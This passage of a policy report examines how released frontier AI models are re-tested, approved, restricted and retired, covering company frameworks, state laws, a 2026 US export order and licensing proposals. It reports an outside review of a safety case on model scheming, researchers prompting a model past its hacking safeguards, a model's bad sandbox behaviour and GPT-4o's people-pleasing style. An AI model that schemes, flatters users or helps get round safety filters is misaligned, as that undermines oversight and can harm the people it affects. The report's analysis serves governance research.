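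The difference could matter for Larch. Connecting it to a browser changes what it can do in practice, but a company using OpenAI's wording might say that the model's capabilities had not changed. OpenAI does have a separate trigger for integrations that materially increase risk, and as a signatory it is still bound by the Code's own text. OpenAI sets no schedule for its lighter evaluations, which it "may from time to time" run, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risk has changed.

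A bad test result can delay a model's release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. The company slowed the release, strengthened the safeguards and put the model on sale 27 days later. OpenAI's 2025 framework is less specific about models already in use. If the company finds reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework sets no deadline for either step and does not require OpenAI to restrict the model while it investigates.

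Google DeepMind relies on warning thresholds that are meant to remain adequate until its next regular round of tests. Under its 2025 framework, it can also revise a safety case after release if monitoring shows a need. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 schedules its first checks during training, after training and before deployment. Microsoft also promises a discussion every six months, but about improving the framework. In its framework from the same month, Meta commits to periodic studies of how its models could cause catastrophic harm but sets no interval, which is a serious gap for a company that has released open-weight models.

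Vague commitments are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without waiting for better science. The study also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. It rated companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and it predates the 2026 documents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

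### An outside review of a safety case

The review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a good test of how long a safety case can last. Six people produced *Lessons from External Review*, dated 27 April 2026, each working on it about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with the company, which clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft at the end. The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then mapped the system and the ways it could cause harm, checked each step of the argument, and made the best arguments they could for the opposite conclusion.

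DeepMind's case has two premises. The first is that a model needs both exceptional stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming, and the second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. The first premise is about models in general, so a counterexample could disprove it for all of them at once. The second relies on test results, which can go out of date when testers find better methods.

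The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In each case, a single change got past ordinary controls without any stealth, and the reviewers argue that a misaligned model with the same access might do as much damage.

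CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, and that a model planning sabotage would have to hide its intention for longer. This may be true, but DeepMind had supported its premise mainly with a short analogy to human employees, so the reviewers were right to call it unproven.

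*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* asks for a justified period of validity and a statement of what behaviour would end it. The case relies on models lacking certain abilities, but DeepMind is working to give its models some of them, such as understanding their own situation, which makes them more useful assistants. Training a successor does not change Gemini 2.5 Pro, but DeepMind could carry the old conclusion over to newer models until the next round of tests, as the model card allows.

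DeepMind could write an end condition in terms of the tests it has published. The case might lapse for any model that passes a stated number of the stealth tests, under any method known at the time. The case would also need a condition about use. It covers "internal deployment", and the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. An argument that is sound for a small research group could fail once the company gives the model access to Search, regardless of the model's test scores.

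The whole review took about four person-months. At that rate, reviewing forty models a year for this one kind of risk would take about 13 full-time reviewers. The figure would be 60 if all six reviewers had worked full time. A regulator would need more time to examine unpublished evidence, but the cost of one outside review is modest for a large developer. Speed is a bigger problem. Google had released Gemini 3 in November 2025, five months before the review appeared, so its findings came too late to affect decisions about what was then the company's newest model.

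### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table lists recurring duties separately from those triggered by an event.

| Duty | When | What the developer examines or reports |
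|---|---|---|
| Review of the published framework | At least once a year | The company's general rules for catastrophic risk |
| Summary for California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models |
| Public transparency report | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | That model |
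| Incident report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The incident |

None of the scheduled duties requires a developer to reassess a particular model that customers are using. The yearly review covers the framework. The quarterly summary could cover a particular model, but only the dangers of using it inside the company, and the developer can propose a different schedule. The transparency report covers a model on sale, but the developer doesn't have to produce another unless it substantially modifies the model.

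If Larch were large enough for the law to apply, its developer would publish a transparency report in January. By the following January, it would have reviewed its framework and sent the state about four summaries. It would not have had to repeat the hacking test, even if outside researchers had shown in August that the original test was too weak. Adding a browser might count as a substantial modification, but the developer decides that itself and explains how in its own framework.

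OpenAI has aligned its framework with these rules. It will assess the framework at least once every 12 months, counting from when SB 53 and the EU's Code took effect, and publish material changes within 30 days. The assessment will consider new capabilities, new safeguards and incidents elsewhere in the industry. The first yearly period under SB 53 ends at the turn of the year, so it is too early to say whether companies take the review seriously or treat it as a formality.

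### New York's RAISE Act, and promises that become enforceable

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law, requiring a yearly review of the framework and regular summaries of the risks of internal use. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Unlike California's law, it also requires large developers to renew a registration every two years. Neither state requires developers to periodically reassess a model after release.

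State law can still affect re-testing indirectly, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that each violation can cost up to $1 million, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company whose framework says "we will re-test every released model each quarter" may break the law if it misses a quarter. A statement that it may run tests from time to time would be hard to violate.

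A fine of this size is small for these companies, but their lawyers still have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording. A legislature that wants regular re-testing would therefore do better to set the interval itself than to enforce whatever interval a company volunteers.

Anthropic makes its most specific promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which is voluntary, and addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. Anthropic (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the policy. If the next Risk Report is overdue in February 2027, Anthropic will have broken a public promise. Whether it will also have broken California law probably depends on whether the compliance framework contains the same promise.

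## What happens when a released model is withdrawn

When a model misses a review or its approval lapses, people are protected only if someone can take the model out of use. How well withdrawal works depends mostly on who holds the weights. In June 2026, the US government got Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models within hours. OpenAI needed two attempts to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and nobody can recall the copies.

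### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong protections against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through that programme in early June, according to Fortune (2026).

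At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by midnight, according to the R Street Institute. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, into writing code that showed how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to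 fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, switching off Fable 5 did very little to limit what attackers could do.

### Whether a chat is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, the department had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

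Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the order's legal basis is doubtful. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreign nationals. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Both require an export. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights or code, and the department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

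Rozenshtein finds the government's legal framework at least plausible. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop hacking tools. But he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

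A law that required a current approval for every hosted model would avoid this argument, because the regulator would only have to show that the approval had ended, rather than prove that a conversation is an export.

### How the models came back

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers can have built much on it, and they could fall back on the older Claude Opus 4.8. A sudden order against a model that had been in use for a year would have done much more damage. The order also hurt security, because the organisations with Mythos 5 lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

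The models returned in two steps. On 26 June Commerce allowed named organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 (Tech Policy Press quotes the letter). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for 19 days. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

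The restored product was slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so some customers would have received answers from a weaker model. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) advised businesses not to expect a simple return to normal. A business that depends on a model would have to retest it after a suspension, much as it would a replacement.

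Critics objected mainly to the process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this order arbitrary because it wasn't based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. The government's motives were unclear because it was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher less sympathetic to the company, who argued that it had described its product as a munition so often that a government eventually believed it.

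The letter's worst defect was that it did not explain the government's concern in any detail, so Anthropic could not tell from it what evidence would end the ban. Under a renewal rule, the developer knows the date and the required evidence in advance. But if the technique had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, a procedure that gave months of notice would have been far too slow. A law with expiry dates would therefore still need a separate emergency power that requires written reasons and has a short time limit.

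### An informal licence with no end date

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on a voluntary framework, under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly ruled out a mandatory licence. Yet on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the treatment of Anthropic made such requests hard to refuse. The think tank is left-leaning and critical of the administration, but the dates support its argument.

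Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the benchmark for deciding which models the framework covers is classified, so a developer has to take part to find out whether its model is covered. According to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 13 October.

Nothing public suggests that a clearance under this practice has an expiry date. A cleared model apparently stays on sale until officials change their minds, as Lutnick's letter allows them to do. Withdrawal therefore depends on events rather than a set date, and officials have not published a list of those events. Customers have no date to plan around, and developers have no regular duty to re-examine their evidence.

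### GPT-4o's long retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying users protested, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some users wanted more time to move their work to the new model, and others preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says GPT-4o was known for its people-pleasing style. A safety reviewer might have objected to the trait users most wanted to keep, so user protests are a poor guide to whether a model should stay available.

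OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o worked. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then it had added ways to make newer models warmer, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. In a service with 100 million daily users, that would still mean 100,000 people had 15 days' notice. But the share would have been much higher in August 2025, when OpenAI first tried to withdraw the model, and the months in between let most people stop using it by choice.

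After GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, outside developers could still build it into their products through OpenAI's programming interface (API). That access ends eleven months later, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its general minimum is six months unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It gave no reason for the shorter notice on its schedule, and a developer complained about it on the company's forum. Some customers may be able to keep using a retired model even after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. An expiry date therefore has to specify which kinds of access end. Otherwise, a model could lose its approval and remain in hundreds of products.

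### What Anthropic keeps after retirement

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It retires models to free computing capacity for new ones. Its *Model deprecations* lists the disadvantages: users have to switch models, researchers can no longer compare old models with new ones, and retirement may create risks to safety and to the models' welfare.

To reduce these downsides, Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It will also write a report on each model's time in use and interview the model about its retirement. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process. Anthropic made an exception and kept it available to paying users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

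Keeping the weights would make an expiry date easier to enforce, because a mistaken or late decision would be reversible. If a regulator let Larch's approval lapse and later found the model safe, the developer could put it back online. Outside testers could also test a retired model again when they had a better method, if the developer gave them access.

### How long hosted models stay in service

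The table uses API dates from endoflife.date, a website that tracks product lifetimes, and from Anthropic. It includes future end dates that the developers have announced.

| Model | Released | End of standard API access | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 | 32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
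| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 | 14 |

The models from 2025 in this table last between 12 and 20 months. Google promised to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, for at least 16 months. These figures understate the average lifetime, since the longest-lived models of 2025, such as GPT-5.2 from December, are still in service and have no end date yet. Lifetimes in consumer products can be much shorter. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT after four months but will keep it in the API for almost 17 months.

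A two-year approval would have expired before retirement for hardly any of the 2025 models. A one-year approval would usually need one renewal, often when the developer was already planning to retire the model. Many developers would probably let the approval lapse, which would bring retirement forward by a few months and do little harm. GPT-4 would have needed three renewals under a one-year rule. The rule would matter most for models like this, which stay in service long after their developers have shifted their attention elsewhere.

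Developers also retire some models before the EU's rules for older models take effect. The AI Act's duties first apply to models as old as Claude Opus 4 and o3 in August 2027, but Claude Opus 4 left Anthropic's API in June and o3 leaves OpenAI's on 11 December. However, Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a regulator could not rely on the developer's schedule alone to tell when a model is no longer available.

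### Why nobody can recall Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December, the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Downloaded copies run without contacting Moonshot, so the company cannot switch them off and may not know that they exist. Users can compress the weights, train them further or combine them with another model, then share the result under a new name. A platform can find exact copies of the original files by their digital fingerprints, but not altered versions. The company may also be unable to withdraw permission to use the model, because common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 grant it permanently.

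A developer has to build in any protection it wants every copy to have before it releases the model. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from its model's training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Every copy starts with that reduction, though further training might undo it, and the reduced score is still well above the predecessor's 33 per cent.

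A lapsed approval could still reach the organisations that distribute or use the model openly.

| Who | What the law could require | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Download platforms | Remove the files | Existing copies and foreign platforms |
| Hosting companies that run the model for customers | Stop offering it | Hosts abroad and disguised versions |
| Public buyers | Stop buying products that contain it | Products whose suppliers hide or do not know which model they use |
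| Banks, hospitals and other regulated firms | Stop using it for regulated work | Unofficial use by staff |
| Private users and criminals | Stop using it | Almost all such use |

Hosting companies are probably the most useful target, since running a large model for many people takes expensive computers that are hard to hide. Public buyers and regulated firms already answer to an authority that can inspect them. The last row is the weakest and also the most important for misuse. If Kimi's approval lapsed, a hospital would stop using it long before a criminal group did.

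The June order would not have worked against Kimi. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's voluntary framework excludes open models and depends on cooperation that Chinese developers are unlikely to give. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that government action after release may fail, particularly with open models.

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) summarises it. The chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, two of the places where a ban could be enforced.

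A delay of years is believable, even though the chairs want to limit adoption now and so have an interest in stressing how hard removal would be. A company that rents GPT-4o knows which product uses it and must stop using it by a set date. A company with its own altered copy of a Chinese model may have built it into several products, and its customers may depend on it without knowing. No shutdown by the developer forces the company or its customers to start replacing it. Public buyers could shorten the delay by requiring suppliers to list in advance the models in their products and the date each approval ends.

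### Chips that need a renewed licence

Some researchers have proposed putting the expiry date into the computer chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes "offline licensing", in which a regulator issues a digitally signed licence for a particular chip. The chip's built-in software checks the signature and allows the chip to work until the licence runs out, after which the owner needs a new one. The owner can load the licence as a file, so the chip does not need an internet connection.

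Petrie's proposal was only a design, but he estimated that a software update could bring a simple version to existing AI chips within a year if they had certain common security features. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 had them. Someone with physical access to a chip might still defeat the lock, although it could be difficult to do this reliably to thousands of chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) similarly argued that much of the necessary technology already existed but needed strengthening against determined attackers.

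Nvidia opposes built-in controls of this kind. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would create weaknesses that hackers and hostile states could exploit. The controls also carry a political risk, because whoever issues the licences could stop a rival's or another country's computers. This worry is hard to dismiss because the reasons for the June order were not explained.

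For released models, the main difficulty is that when a chip's licence ends, the chip stops running every model, not just Kimi. The regulator could renew licences only for operators who promise not to run models whose approval has lapsed, but it would still have to check that they kept the promise. Chips already in use without the update, and chips from countries outside the scheme, would keep working.

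A developer could instead tie renewal to the model by encrypting the weights so that only a protected part of a chip could read them, and issuing a key that expires. Chipmakers already sell processors with such protected areas. This could let a hospital run Larch on its own machines while Larch's developer keeps the ability to end access. But the hospital could not freely inspect or change the weights, so Larch would no longer be an open-weight model in the usual sense. The scheme would also fail if one unencrypted copy leaked, and it would not work for weights that Moonshot has already published.

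### Sudden and announced withdrawals

For hosted models, the notice in these cases ranged from a few hours for Fable 5 to six months under OpenAI's general policy. Customers use that time to try a replacement, rewrite their prompts and check that it does the job. They may also have to repeat any fine-tuning, because OpenAI shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions of a model together with the original. One thread on OpenAI's forum is a request to keep GPT-4.1 until a replacement behaves the same way. A hasty change can itself be dangerous if a hospital has to adopt a model it has not tested on its patients.

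Leaving a model in place can also harm people, often those who are not its customers. If attackers can use Larch to break into company networks, six months' notice gives them six more months to do it. Notice also prolongs the risk from a model that behaves badly when left to work alone, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Anthropic's sandbox tests. Anthropic set that model's earliest retirement date at 5 February 2027, a year after its release, without reference to those tests.

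An end date announced years ahead would spare customers most of the disruption, but only if they believed it. European device makers learned that deadlines get extended when too many people depend on the product. A model's customers might likewise ignore a distant date and then jointly ask for an extension. Naming a replacement and testing it in advance would make the date more credible.

Restrictions short of withdrawal can reduce the harm on both sides. Commerce allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the controls on Fable 5, and the EU can also restrict a model without recalling it. A regulator with doubts about Larch could first remove its browser access or close it to new customers, while existing customers moved away from it.

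Until the regulator decides whether to renew a model's approval, customers do not know whether the model will remain available. Suppose Larch's one-year approval ends on 15 January. To give customers the 60 days' notice that Anthropic gives, the regulator would have to decide by mid-November. If its assessment took three months, the developer would have to apply in mid-August, only seven months after release. Unless the regulator required an update, the evidence for Larch's second year would be five months old when that year began. Giving customers more notice makes the evidence older, so a short approval period also requires a fast review.

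## Proposals for scheduled review and time-limited approval of AI models

Most proposals for reassessing AI models after release specify a review interval, a list of triggering events, or both, and leave the approval in force until somebody withdraws it. Few seem to set a fixed expiry date for an individual model's approval. Under many proposals, the review covers the developer as a whole, so an old model could pass through several reviews without anyone testing it again.

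### Audit findings that lapse when their assumptions fail

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed timetable in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want independent auditors with access to confidential information to check leading developers' safety and security, with more frequent checks on whatever changes faster. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Releases, further training and serious incidents would each trigger a review. Automated monitoring would track what changes fastest, such as a model's behaviour and how people use it.

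Each certificate would specify the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers, and define what counts as a material change. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until a new review. If Larch's developer added a browser in May, the January finding could no longer be relied on until that review. The paper also allows certificates to expire after a set period, but does not suggest a length.

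A downgrade constrains a company much less than an expired licence does, because the company can keep selling the model. Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require audits and governments to clarify insurance for AI risks, which could give a downgrade some commercial consequences.

The automatic version also depends on monitoring that hardly exists yet. Certificates that degrade automatically belong to the third of the paper's four levels of assurance. That level was infeasible as of January 2026, according to the paper, which gives early 2027 as an uncertain earliest date. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and rely heavily on the company's own statements, so their conclusions go out of date quickly. There is also no agreement yet on how large a change in capability should require a new certificate.

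The paper defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best. A model like GPT-4, which stayed in service for 43 months, could therefore fall outside the scheme while customers still used it, unless the auditor included it in the review of the company.

### Safety cases with a period of validity

A developer could also write the limits of an approval into the safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a pattern for a "living safety case", in which the developer dates each piece of evidence, traces it to a version of the system, and links measurable indicators to the claims they support. If an indicator crosses its alert threshold, the developer knows which claim to re-examine. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds a similar practice in safety-critical fields and calls it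 "continuous recertification".

The pattern does not set dates for reviews. It also bases the case for approving a new version partly on a comparison with an old one, which works only if the old version's approval is still sound. The EU Code's use of reference models has the same weakness. An indicator can warn only of problems that someone thought to measure, and nobody had thought to measure the behaviour in Anthropic's 2026 break-ins.

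The closest thing to a fixed expiry date is in a worked example from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). A company called RobotCorp uses an AI system that can merge its own code changes into the company's software. The main safety claim covers three months. If the company moves to a new version of the underlying model during that time, the system loses permission to merge code until somebody revalidates it.

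This is a sensible design because the restriction is proportionate to the doubt about the system. After a lapse, the company loses some convenience but can still use the system to draft code for people to check. Larch's developer could similarly withdraw the program that runs code when a finding lapses and keep the chat window open. However, RobotCorp would be enforcing the time limit on itself, and could extend it under commercial pressure.

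### Yearly reassessment by the buyer

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* (March 2026), part of a framework for American criminal justice agencies that use AI, recommends reassessing "substantial-risk" systems every year. It also recommends that the vendor carry out a new full assessment if the system changes or shows errors, if an agency uses it for a new purpose or population, if rights concerns arise, or if the relevant law or policy changes.

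An agency must stop using a system at once if a reassessment puts it in the prohibited class. The appendix names no penalty for a late reassessment, but it advises agencies to negotiate these duties into their contracts. A police force could let its approval of a product lapse after 12 months unless the vendor supplied a new assessment. This would need no new law and would work even for a product built on an open-weight model, but only for customers with enough bargaining power.

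### Licences without a term

Licensing proposals from 2023 and 2024 concentrated on whether a developer should need permission. Anderljung and colleagues (2023) discussed licences for deploying powerful models and also for developing them, because models can leak or be stolen before release. They cited a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent of respondents supported a regulator that approves certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does for drugs. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, added that developers should have to continue testing deployed models to keep their licences, but did not propose a renewal date.

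Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) considers renewal and rejects it. Its proposed scheme follows the US certification of aircraft types. A regulator would agree a list of requirements with the developer, check the evidence for each one, and issue a card listing the permitted forms of release. Any other form of release would be illegal, so Larch's developer would need permission before adding a browser.

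Salvador argues that certificates "need not require regular renewal" because AI capabilities advance so quickly. This argument is reasonable for a model that its developer will replace within a year, but weak for one that stays in service much longer. In place of renewal, Salvador proposes that the regulator and the developer periodically retest the model with the best available methods. The regulator would also use incident reports and inspections, and could suspend or revoke the certificate. The plan sets no interval for the tests, though it notes that the FDA reviews data on approved drugs every six to twelve months.

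*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes separate licences for training large models, running large computing sites and building applications on licensed models. The regulator could revoke licences, delete systems that break its prohibitions and order shutdowns. These are the harshest sanctions in any of the proposals, but none of the licences has a stated term, so a developer would keep its licence until the regulator found a reason to revoke it.

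### Bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains more dates than any of the licensing plans. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July. It went to committee that day and had not moved further by September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

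A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to register and renew its registration every year. It would provide much the same details as New York's RAISE Act requires for registration, but the penalty for operating without registering would be ten times as high, at $10,000 a day. The developer would also have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework.

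The largest developers, with at least $10 billion of AI spending and revenue above $5 billion over three years, would also need a government-licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable. This is a better test than the auditor's compliance check, because a company can fully comply with a poor framework. But the bill does not require the verifier to retest each released model.

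If the verifier determines that an earlier finding is no longer valid, it must report this within seven days. The company has another seven days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has seven to judge whether that is enough. The model can stay on sale throughout, unless the commerce secretary issues an emergency order.

The bill puts expiry dates on orders to suspend or restrict a model. The secretary could issue an order if a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. Each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. If the government did nothing, the restriction would end and the model would return, which is the opposite of what happens when an approval expires. An order would also have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, which Commerce's letter to Anthropic in June did not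 do.

An emergency order would also cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. Someone independently running a downloaded copy could keep using it.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in this area, including any requirement to get certification or approval before release. A state therefore probably could not create expiring approvals for models, but it could still set conditions on its own agencies' purchase or use of AI.

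Two other bills would create federal testing or review. A 2025 bill would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A September 2026 bill from Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

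The table compares the proposals that set out continuing duties in some detail.

| Proposal | What the reviewer examines | Interval | Consequence of a lapse or a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | The company, its models and its safeguards | Yearly or half-yearly for slow-changing matters, plus events and monitoring | The auditor downgrades the finding |
| RobotCorp's safety case | One AI system inside a company | Three months, and every change of model | After a change of model, no merging of code until revalidation |
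| Council on Criminal Justice | A system that an agency uses | Yearly, plus five kinds of event | The agency stops using a system reclassified as prohibited |
| Salvador | A certified model | Periodic tests, no interval named | The regulator can fine the developer, or suspend or revoke the certificate |
| ControlAI | Developers, computing sites and applications | None named | The regulator can remove licences and order shutdowns |
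| *FRONTIER Act* | Mainly the company | Yearly audit and registration; a verifier's report every six months for the largest | Fines, or an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |

### Choosing an interval: an illustration

None of these proposals bases its interval on data, but a simple calculation can show how the pace of change, the interval and the triggers interact. The rates below are assumptions, because nobody has measured the real ones.

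Suppose that material changes arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, and that a single change is enough to put a finding out of date. A review every *T* years brings the finding fully up to date at once. The chance that no change has occurred by time *t* after a review is e^(−rt). Averaged over the whole interval, the finding is current for a share (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT) of the time, so it is out of date for

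1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT).

For a model with two material changes a year and a yearly review, *rT* is 2 and e^(−2) is about 0.135. The review's finding is current for (1 − 0.135)/2, or 43 per cent, of the time and out of date for the other 57 per cent.

| Material changes a year | Time between reviews | Share of time out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 37% |
| 2 | 10 years | 95% |
| 2 | 1 year | 57% |
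| 2 | 6 months | 37% |
| 2 | 3 months | 21% |
| 2, of which triggers catch three quarters | 1 year | 21% |

The result depends only on *r* multiplied by *T*. A power plant with one material change per decade and a review every ten years therefore gets the same result as an AI model with two material changes a year and a review every six months.

The last row shows the case where triggers immediately reveal three quarters of the changes and the developer deals with each change they reveal. Only the remaining changes, one every two years on average, can leave the finding out of date. Yearly reviews with good triggers do as well as quarterly reviews without them. If each triggered reassessment covered everything, it would also catch changes that earlier triggers missed, and the share would fall to 14 per cent. But if triggers led only to narrow fixes and there were no scheduled review, missed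 changes would accumulate and the finding would eventually stay out of date.

Each additional yearly review adds less than the one before. If there are two changes a year, a second yearly review adds about 73 days on which the finding is current. Going from two reviews to four adds 57 more days, or about 28 per extra review. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, improving the triggers may be a better use of money than a third or fourth audit.

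The calculation's least realistic assumption is that a review takes no time. If each review took three months and used only the evidence available when it started, the finding from half-yearly reviews would be out of date 62 per cent of the time, which is worse than with yearly reviews that gave instant results. A regulator that halved the interval between reviews without hiring more staff could easily cause such delays.

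Several other assumptions fail in practice:

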